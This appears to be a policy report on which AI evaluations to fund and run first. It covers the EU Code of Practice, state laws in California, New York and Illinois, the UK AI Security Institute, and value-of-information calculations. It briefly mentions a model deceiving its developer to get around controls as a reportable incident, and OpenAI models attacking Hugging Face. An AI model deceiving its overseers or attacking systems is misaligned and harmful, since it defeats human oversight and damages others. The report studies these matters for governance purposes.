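The presentation also described tests of agents' abilities as "especially neglected among evaluations". This is compatible with the DeepMind count, since capability evaluation could be crowded overall and still include very few of the tests the funder wanted. Most benchmarks in 2023 consisted of self-contained questions, and very few tested whether an agent could complete hours of professional work.

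These grants come from one funder with a special interest in catastrophes, so they don't represent the whole field. Public institutions fund other research as part of their ordinary work, as the Banque de France and Statistics Canada did when they studied hiring.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's Code contains the most detailed official guidance on what developers of advanced models should assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

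Developers have some discretion over which risks they assess beyond the four that the Code names, which include cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code requires them to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and equal treatment.

The developer then decides which of these risks count as "systemic". To qualify, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. Emotional dependence on chatbots may affect many people, but much weaker models can also cause it, so a developer could argue that it fails the first condition. The developer can't use that argument to avoid assessing the four named risks.

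The Code is more flexible about methods. Model evaluations may measure capabilities, propensities or effects, and the suggested methods range from sets of questions to uplift studies. Developers must also collect background information, for which the Code suggests surveys and community consultations about effects on vulnerable groups. After release, they must monitor the model, for example by gathering user feedback or supporting academic research.

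Most of these methods are only suggestions, but the Code is stricter about how developers decide whether one of the four named risks is acceptable. They must define risk levels in terms of the model's capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates, so the Code requires evaluation at the capability layer. It also calls for some evidence from use after release, but lets developers decide whether to collect it through a proper human interaction study. It permits systemic impact evaluations but does not make them a condition of release.

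Harmful manipulation doesn't fit easily into this arrangement. The persuasion experiments showed that whether a model can change people's minds depends on the people as well as the model. A developer could still define a risk level by how far the model shifts opinions in a controlled experiment. That threshold would describe a capability, but measuring it would require a human interaction evaluation.

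Hugging Face's *Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* criticised an early version of the Code. The company feared that developers would spend so much effort on poorly understood risks that too little would remain for risks with better evidence. It also warned against handling the latter only at the model level, without regard to context. The final Code partly addresses the second concern by including consultations and monitoring after release. The first concern is harder to dismiss, because developers still have much more freedom to leave out discrimination than to leave out bioweapons.

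The law doesn't yet cover all models equally. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. Smaller companies that use as much computing power have lighter reporting duties.

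An analysis by the California State Assembly defines these catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths in Shevlane and colleagues' definition of "extreme", but it still excludes most everyday harms.

SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a company should run. According to the Assembly's analysis, developers must disclose "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, but don't have to meet any particular standard. A developer could describe benchmarks, uplift studies or both, so the law doesn't formally favour any layer of evaluation. In practice it probably encourages dangerous capability evaluations, because companies' existing frameworks for catastrophic risk rely on capability thresholds.

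Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53, which concentrates on how companies develop advanced models, with the Colorado AI Act, which also addresses how organisations later deploy "high-risk" systems. A rule about deployment is a more natural place for lawmakers to ask a particular hospital or employer for evidence.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also concentrates on catastrophic harm. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception instead. Looking only at laws about the most advanced models would therefore understate American lawmakers' interest in everyday harms. But a ban on discrimination doesn't necessarily require anyone to run an evaluation before harm occurs.

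Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises developers to prepare a framework and review it at least once a year. Like the California law, the New York law largely lets developers choose which layer to evaluate.

The RAISE Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Such reports can reveal behavior in practice that tests might have missed. But they cover only serious incidents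 that somebody notices, so they can't replace a study of how the model affects ordinary users.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required third-party audits, but legislators dropped them from the final law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced models, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An independent auditor may make a company's claims about risk more trustworthy, but an audit mandate doesn't by itself require human interaction or systemic impact evaluations.

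The US government has supported broader testing, including field tests, through NIST's ARIA pilot, but the pilot was a research programme and created no legal duty.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

In 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "Security" suggests a focus on hackers, terrorists and hostile states, and much of the institute's work fits that description. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its six areas of risk. The other two are human influence and societal resilience.

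The institute studies how AI influences people mainly through laboratory experiments with human participants. It investigates whether AI can persuade or deceive them, whether they form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether a system can influence them without their noticing. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective questions another player to work out whether that player is lying. The institute also plans to study whether people who ask AI for advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

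Societal resilience was a new area for the institute in 2025. It plans to track how businesses and individuals use AI, and to combine data with interviews, case studies and field observation. It wants to learn about widespread overreliance, unstable markets, job losses and dangerous dependence on AI in critical infrastructure. These are systemic impact evaluations, although the institute has "security" in its name.

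Even in the more traditional security areas, the institute plans to supplement tests of models alone with uplift studies of criminal misuse and of hacking by people with little expertise. Its agenda therefore includes all three layers, but when the institute published it, the cyber team had already built more than 80 automated evaluations, while most of the work on societal resilience was still only planned.

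The agenda gives no budget for each area, so it doesn't show how much the institute spends on societal research. Its criteria favour severe and widespread harms, threats to national security, and risks that the most advanced models make worse. Bias is not one of the six areas. The institute has no power to make developers act on its findings, unlike the regulators who enforce the EU's AI Act.

### Who is best placed to do each kind

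In Weidinger and Isaac's division of roles, model developers mainly test capabilities, application developers and public authorities study users, and wider stakeholders assess effects on society. These groups share responsibility for each task, but whoever is best placed to do it takes the largest part.

The reasons are partly practical. A model developer can test a system during training and has access to versions without safeguards. A company that builds a tutoring app on the same model knows its pupils' ages and what they are trying to learn. Governments can often obtain employment or health records covering millions of people, which no app developer has.

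Developers have the best access to their own models, but they also have a commercial interest in the test results, so they may not be the evaluators outsiders should trust most. The EU Code addresses this by asking developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A developer need not provide this access if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment.

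Outsiders also depend on developers for evidence about users and society. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on Anthropic's published data about how people use Claude. According to Reuel and colleagues, third parties test well for bias and harmful content, but only developers can provide authoritative information about matters such as data sources, labour practices and infrastructure. Making researchers responsible for systemic impacts is of limited use if a developer won't disclose how much electricity a model consumed.

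The roles overlap when one company both develops a model and sells the application. OpenAI developed GPT-4o and ran ChatGPT, so it had records of user feedback and could change the model when users complained. A hospital that builds its own system on GPT-4o would know more about its patients but have much less control over the model.

The EU Code and the California, New York and Illinois laws place their main duties on companies that develop advanced models. These companies are best placed to evaluate capabilities, so the emphasis on capability partly reflects whom lawmakers chose to regulate. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluations of particular applications probably belong under the rules for their own fields, such as medicine. That division of labour could be sensible, but application developers and authorities would need to do their part. A small company using somebody else's model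 may have neither the staff for a long user study nor a legal duty to pay for one.

Independent researchers fill some of these gaps, but they concentrate on the models that get the most attention. Reuel and colleagues found the most third-party evaluations for American models, followed by Chinese ones. A school that chooses a less popular model because it works in a local language may find almost no independent evidence about it at any layer.

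## What does the ranking depend on?

A developer, a regulator and a charitable fund could agree on all the evidence about capability tests and user studies and still pay for different evaluations, because they have different decisions to make. Economists treat a study as information that somebody buys to make a better decision. On this view, a study that could not have changed any decision was a waste of money, however accurate it was.

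### The value of information

Health economists use this idea, called value of information, to choose between research projects. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three treatments, X, Y and Z, and five equally likely ways the uncertainty about them could resolve. Treatment Y has the highest average benefit, at 13 units of health per patient, so a health service should choose it on present evidence. But Y is the best in only two of the five possibilities. If the service could find out which possibility was true, it would pick the best treatment every time, and the average benefit would rise to 15 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 2 units per patient.

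Those 2 units are a probability multiplied by a gain. Perfect information would change the choice 60% of the time, and each change would gain 3.3 units on average:

0.6 × 3.3 ≈ 2.

For 100 patients a year over five years, the total comes to 943 units after discounting later benefits. If the health service is willing to pay $50,000 per unit, the total is worth about $47 million, and a study that costs more is not worth doing. A cheaper study may not be worth doing either, because real studies leave some uncertainty.

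The same reasoning gives a rough measure for AI evaluations:

value for money = (chance that the result changes the decision × loss avoided if it does) / cost.

The loss avoided has to be net of any loss the change itself causes, such as a delayed product or harmless requests blocked by a safeguard. The result can be negative, as when OpenAI was encouraged by its user trial to launch a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew.

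Nobody has good figures for these quantities across AI evaluations, so the numbers in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

### The break-even point

Suppose a capability test and a user study cost the same. The capability test changes a decision 2% of the time, because most models do about as well as everyone expected. The user study changes one 30% of the time. The capability test is the better purchase only if

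0.02 × (loss it averts) > 0.30 × (loss the user study averts),

so the loss it averts has to be more than 15 times as large. If the test becomes saturated and changes a decision only 0.5% of the time, the factor rises to 60.

The ranking depends as much on cost as on the chance that an evaluation changes a decision, and user studies usually cost more than capability tests. The table shows how many times larger the loss averted by the capability test must be for that test to come first.

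| Chance that the capability test changes the decision | Equal cost | User study costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 60 | 6 |

Even a test that could prevent a catastrophe may not reach a ratio of 15, because the loss averted is an expected loss and most dangerous models would probably never cause the worst outcome. Suppose the capability test leads a developer to hold back a model that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an epidemic with 10 million deaths, which averts an expected 1,000 deaths. Suppose the user study leads a developer to fix a chatbot that would have contributed to 50 deaths. The ratio is then 20, so at equal cost the capability test comes first if it changes decisions 2% of the time, but not if it changes them 0.5% of the time. If the chance of the epidemic was only 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 2 and the user study comes first in both cases.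 Two people who agree about how good the tests are can therefore still rank them differently if they disagree about the chance of the epidemic, which neither test measures.

How likely an evaluation is to change a decision depends on what the decision-maker is already doing. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove in a simple economic model that a finding has no value if the best response would be the same whatever it showed. A developer that already applies its strictest biological safeguards to every new model is close to that position, so another easy biology test will not help it. A harder test might help if the result could lead the developer to restrict access further, or could show that some of the safeguards are safe to relax.

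### Screening before studying

Evaluators can also use a quick test to decide where a more intensive one is needed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations that the company supplements with expert-led "deep dives". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has discussed how developers can identify the training runs that warrant more extensive evaluation.

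Suppose a capability screen costs 1 and a study with people costs 10. If the screen rules out a share r of the cases, the average cost per case is

1 + 10(1 − r),

which is less than 10 only when r is above 10%. Studying 100 possible misuses of a model would cost 1,000. A screen that ruled out 40 of them would reduce the total to 700, but one that ruled out only five would raise it to 1,050.

For harms that need no advanced ability, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, r is zero. A team worried about these harms would still have to run every study after the screen, so it should skip the screen and start by studying users or testing how the model tends to treat them.

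The calculation also assumes that the screen never clears a dangerous case. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, arguments for a model's safety often assume that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it doesn't show in evaluations, and that evaluators will see precursors first. If either assumption is false, the screen may rule out cases that needed a study. Let m be the share of all cases in which the screen misses a danger that the study would have caught, and L the loss from each. Screening then saves, per case,

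10r − 1 − mL.

If r is 40% and m is 1%, screening costs more than it saves once a missed danger costs more than 300, or 30 times the price of a study. An epidemic would cost far more, so saving money is a poor reason to rely on a screen for the most severe harms.

A better reason is that nobody can afford to study everything. Suppose evaluators have only 500 to spend on the 100 misuses. Without a screen they can study 50 at random, and should find half of the dangerous ones. With a screen that rules out 40, they spend 100 on screening and 400 on studying 40 of the remaining 60. If the screen wrongly clears one dangerous misuse in ten, they find

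0.9 × (40 / 60) = 60%

of the dangerous ones. On these figures the screen improves the search as long as it misses fewer than a quarter of the dangers.

How many it misses depends on whether its tests cover the right levels of ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this by placing dangers on a single scale. Evaluators see only the highest level that a test reveals, which may be below the model's true level. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k and the model is a distance x past a threshold, the chance that evaluators notice is

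1 − e^(−kx).

If k is 1, evaluators have a 63% chance of noticing when the model is one unit past the threshold and an 86% chance when it is two units past. If k is half as large, the model has to be twice as far past the threshold for them to have the same chance. If no test covers the range between the threshold and the model's true level, they cannot notice at all. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing investment between tests near the estimated frontier, which track steady progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late evaluators discover a large jump. A single scale is a simplification, since a model can be good at hacking and poor at biology.

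It is also hard to know which cheap evaluations can show when to run costly ones, and Coefficient Giving lists this among its open research questions. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models' exam scores would have been a poor guide, because they were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models.

The easy first step could be a check of data a company already collects, rather than a capability test. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Having human reviewers score 2,611 of its interviews took considerable work, but the company also had daily counts of support tickets. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, and the reviewers' scores improved over the same period after the researchers adjusted for how strict each reviewer was. Users who have a bad experience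 often don't complain, so tickets can't replace a proper study, but a company could use a sudden rise in complaints to decide where to run one.

### Three factors in a risk

It helps to write a risk as three factors:

risk = P(ability) × P(harmful use | ability) × expected harm given use.

Capability tests help estimate the chance that a model has a given ability. Studies of users help estimate the chance that people will use the model in a way that causes harm, whether through deliberate misuse, accident or overreliance. Studies of institutions help estimate how much damage follows, for instance by finding out how quickly hospitals can restore their computers after an attack.

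The most useful test addresses an uncertain factor that could change the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and would remove a risk completely, so a developer should add it whenever the risk is above 20. In the table, the two alternatives in each pair are equally likely.

| Case | Chance of ability | Chance of harmful use, given ability | Harm given use | Risk | Test worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
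| New hacking skill | 0% or 100% | 10% to 30% | 1,000 | 0, or 100 to 300 | Capability test |
| Companion chatbot | 100% | 1% or 15% | 200 | 2 or 30 | User study |
| Hacking skill already shown | 100% | 10% to 90% | 1,000 | 100 to 900 | Neither |

For the new hacking skill, the expected risk is about 100, so without more information the developer should add the safeguard. A perfect capability test has a 50% chance of showing that the skill is missing, which would save the developer 20, so the test is worth 10 on average. Research on how many people would misuse the skill is worth nothing here, because even if only 10% of the possible misuse happened, the expected risk would be 50 and the developer would still want the safeguard.

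For the companion chatbot, the expected risk is 16 and the safeguard costs 20, so the developer would not add it. A perfect user study would reveal the higher risk half the time. The developer would then spend 20 to avoid a loss of 30, saving 10, so the study is worth 5 on average. Testing whether the chatbot can hold a conversation is worth nothing.

When the model has already shown the hacking skill, the probability of misuse is uncertain by a factor of nine. The safeguard is worth adding anywhere in that range, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision. Fenwick and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where the most uncertain factor is not always the one that most needs study.

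Real developers can choose among different safeguards, not just whether to add one, and research on misuse could still help them choose. The factors also affect each other. A model that gets better at hacking may attract more criminals and cause more damage in each attack, so a capability test can also provide some information about misuse and harm.

### Which way each consideration pushes

The case for starting with tests that developers can run before release, which are mostly capability tests, is stronger when the possible harms are severe and irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting is less risky when mistakes are easy to correct, which makes studies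 of real use more attractive.

Sometimes a decision-maker can limit the damage while collecting evidence. Fenwick and colleagues discuss treatments that require a hospital to buy equipment or put up a building, which means it can't recover the money if the treatment disappoints. A health service can pay for such a treatment only when the patient is enrolled in research, and decide about everyone else once the results arrive. A developer does something similar when it first releases a model to a small group and studies how they use it. This works for risks that show up in a small group, but not for a model whose weights are already public.

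Fast progress favours evaluations that are cheap to repeat. In Zhang and Esposito's model, if each evaluation is fairly precise, the best interval between evaluations is

h = √(2c / (κv)),

where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ is how much it costs the company to be wrong about the system, and v is how fast the system changes in ways the company hasn't recorded. If v quadruples, the company should evaluate twice as often. An evaluation that costs 100 times as much should happen a tenth as often. For the interviewing agent, the researchers estimated that after about five weeks the uncertainty had grown as large as the biggest change they saw after any software update, although they call this estimate imprecise.

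Slow studies also lose value because nobody can use the results until the study ends. If a decision matters for 24 months, a study that takes 16 can improve only the last eight. But fast progress weakens capability tests too, because models start scoring near the maximum. And some findings about people outlast the model in the study. Knowing how patients describe their symptoms will probably still be useful after their chatbot is obsolete.

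Validity can favour either kind of evaluation. A model's failure on a careful test of an ability is fairly good evidence against harms that require that ability, but high scores have been a poor guide to what users achieve. Poor validity is therefore mainly a reason to run studies with people once a model scores well. Such studies also have measurement problems. Two people who reviewed the same batches of AI job interviews gave scores that differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 between March and August 2026. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores levelled off, which hid the improvement. A company that repeats a user study with different judges could miss an improvement in the same way.

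Neglect is mostly a reason to put studies with people first, since they made up about one in seven evaluations in Google DeepMind's 2023 count. The first good study of a question is more likely to change a decision than the tenth. But neglect is a rough guide. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, explain that ranking diseases by the harm they cause can reveal neglected areas of medicine, but not which studies to run within them. A question may also be neglected because it is too hard to answer, or because nobody could act on the answer.

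The ranking also depends on who is deciding and which losses they count. Minelli and Baio note that lost working time matters to society as a whole but is irrelevant to a health service that considers only the cost of health care. Similarly, when a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients and the hospital bear most of the loss, so a developer that counted only its own costs would spend too little on testing for this risk. It might also spend too little on studying dependence if dependent users keep paying. The decider's powers matter too, because a developer can retrain a model, whereas a school that uses it can usually only stop using it or change how pupils use it.

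### Whether anyone will act

In Zhang and Esposito's model, evaluations have no gross value for organisations that can't respond to what they learn, so these organisations lose whatever the evaluations cost. This applies equally to benchmarks and user studies.

The 2025 LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* predicted that evaluation results would have little effect in practice on companies' safeguards or their training and release decisions. If so, even the 2% in the break-even example may be too high for capability tests.

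A capability evaluation affected such decisions in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. That threshold includes being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

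Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Its models' attack on Hugging Face had contributed to these decisions, so the evaluation doesn't fully explain them.

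OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, and that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work. The evaluation changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra but did not prevent its release.

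One case can't show how often capability tests change decisions, but this one shows that a test can matter a great deal when the company has decided in advance what a result would mean. OpenAI had first published its framework in 2023. Such rules can change, though. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy set out the safeguards each capability level required and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with one that relies more on overall assessments of risk.

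At present this consideration favours capability tests, because companies have attached more of their formal rules to them. That advantage depends partly on what companies choose to do. If a developer promised to withdraw a companion product if a trial found a certain increase in loneliness, the trial would become more valuable without any change to its design. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators report which decisions their results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions. *From More to Better* (2026) similarly argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decisions, partly because each additional evaluation makes the overall results harder to interpret. Rare but damaging failures might justify blocking a launch even when average quality has improved, while a weakness in one kind of debugging task might just go on a list of things to fix.

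### A developer before release

A developer with a new model usually has days or weeks to decide whether to release it, restrict it, add safeguards or delay. A trial that takes a year can't inform that decision unless someone ran it earlier on a similar model. The developer should therefore start with quick tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm, and run more demanding tests wherever it can't rule one out.

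The order changes for abilities that the model is already known to have. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release because the models themselves were limited. That reasoning no longer applies to Astra's hacking ability. Once a developer has accepted that a model can do something dangerous, testing that ability again has little value unless the test could reveal a higher level that calls for stronger measures. The developer needs to know whether its safeguards work and how much real attackers could still achieve, so it should next spend money on trying to defeat the safeguards and on uplift studies.

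For harms such as flattery and dependence, the developer can run cheap propensity tests before release and then study a small group of users. If it plans to publish the weights, it needs more of this evidence beforehand, even if gathering it delays the release.

For most developers, then, capability tests come first in time and should have the most power to stop a release over severe harms, but they don't need to get most of the next year's evaluation budget.

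### A health regulator

A regulator considering an AI tool for advising patients faces almost the opposite problem. Leading models clearly have a lot of medical knowledge, but it is uncertain what patients will tell the tool and what they will do with its answers. A study with patients is therefore more valuable than another capability test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that organisations deciding whether to use AI lack this kind of evidence because most evaluation still focuses on what models can do.

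A medical exam can still be a useful screen. A tool that fails the exam should be rejected without a patient study, whereas a model that fails a weapons test may be safe to release without an uplift study. At the illustrative costs of 1 for the exam and 10 for the patient study, screening with the exam lowers the expected cost if more than one tool in ten fails. A tool that passes should still be tested with patients before it is approved.

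The regulator also has to decide what happens during the trial. Suppose 2 million patients would use a tool over its useful life. There is an 80% chance that it prevents three deaths per 100,000 patients and a 20% chance that it causes five. On average it prevents

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4

deaths per 100,000. If a trial reveals which case is true, the regulator can keep the tool only if it helps, which raises the average to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The table shows the expected number of deaths prevented, leaving out the cost of the trial.

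| Regulator's choice | Trial takes half the tool's useful life | Trial takes a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a trial | 28 | 28 |
| Wait for the trial | 24 | 36 |
| Approve during the trial, withdraw if harmful | 38 | 43 |

With these numbers, waiting for a slow trial is worse than having no trial, because so many patients go without a tool that probably helps. Approving the tool during the trial is best, provided the regulator can withdraw it. Withdrawal may be impractical if hospitals have already replaced their telephone advice lines with the tool. In that case, the regulator should wait if the trial is quick, or restrict the tool to patients in the trial.

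Fenwick and colleagues warn that early approval also gives companies less reason to pay for further research. A regulator that approves a tool during a trial should therefore make finishing the trial a condition of approval. It should also set up the comparison group before most patients have started using AI anyway.

### A philanthropic funder

A funder doesn't release models or approve products. Its grants prevent harm only if somebody else uses the results, so the chance of changing a decision is itself a product:

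chance that a decider uses the result × chance that the result changes the decision.

The funder also has to ask what would have happened without its money. If there is a 60% chance that a developer would have paid for the same test, the grant's expected value is 40% of the test's value.

Expert consensus gives the funder limited help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines research proposals from the first *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of research priorities, revised using feedback from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Under risk assessment, it lists both research on dangerous capabilities and research on AI's effects on society, so the funder still has to decide which to support first.

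Reuse can make a benchmark more valuable to a funder than to any single developer. Suppose a benchmark informs 20 release decisions before it becomes obsolete. If it has a 2% chance of changing each decision, it changes 0.4 decisions on average, more than a user study that has a 30% chance of changing one. If the chance is only 0.5%, the benchmark changes 0.1 decisions on average, fewer than the user study's 0.3. A funder's ranking therefore depends heavily on how long the benchmark will stay difficult and whether a user study could inform more than one decision. A large laboratory trial might inform several by showing what scores on different benchmarks mean for real users.

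The funder's purpose can outweigh all of this. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call dealt with catastrophic risks, so the losses could easily exceed the break-even factor if the tests were likely enough to prevent them. The funder also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, so that a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Companies and governments would find such a result harder to dismiss than another failure to rule the risk out. A fund for patients or children would usually get more from studies of the products those groups already use, because those products already have the abilities that matter.

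Either fund could also pay to make it more likely that the evidence leads to a decision. For example, before a trial begins, the fund could ask a regulator to state publicly which result would change its guidance, and choose another project if the regulator can't name one.
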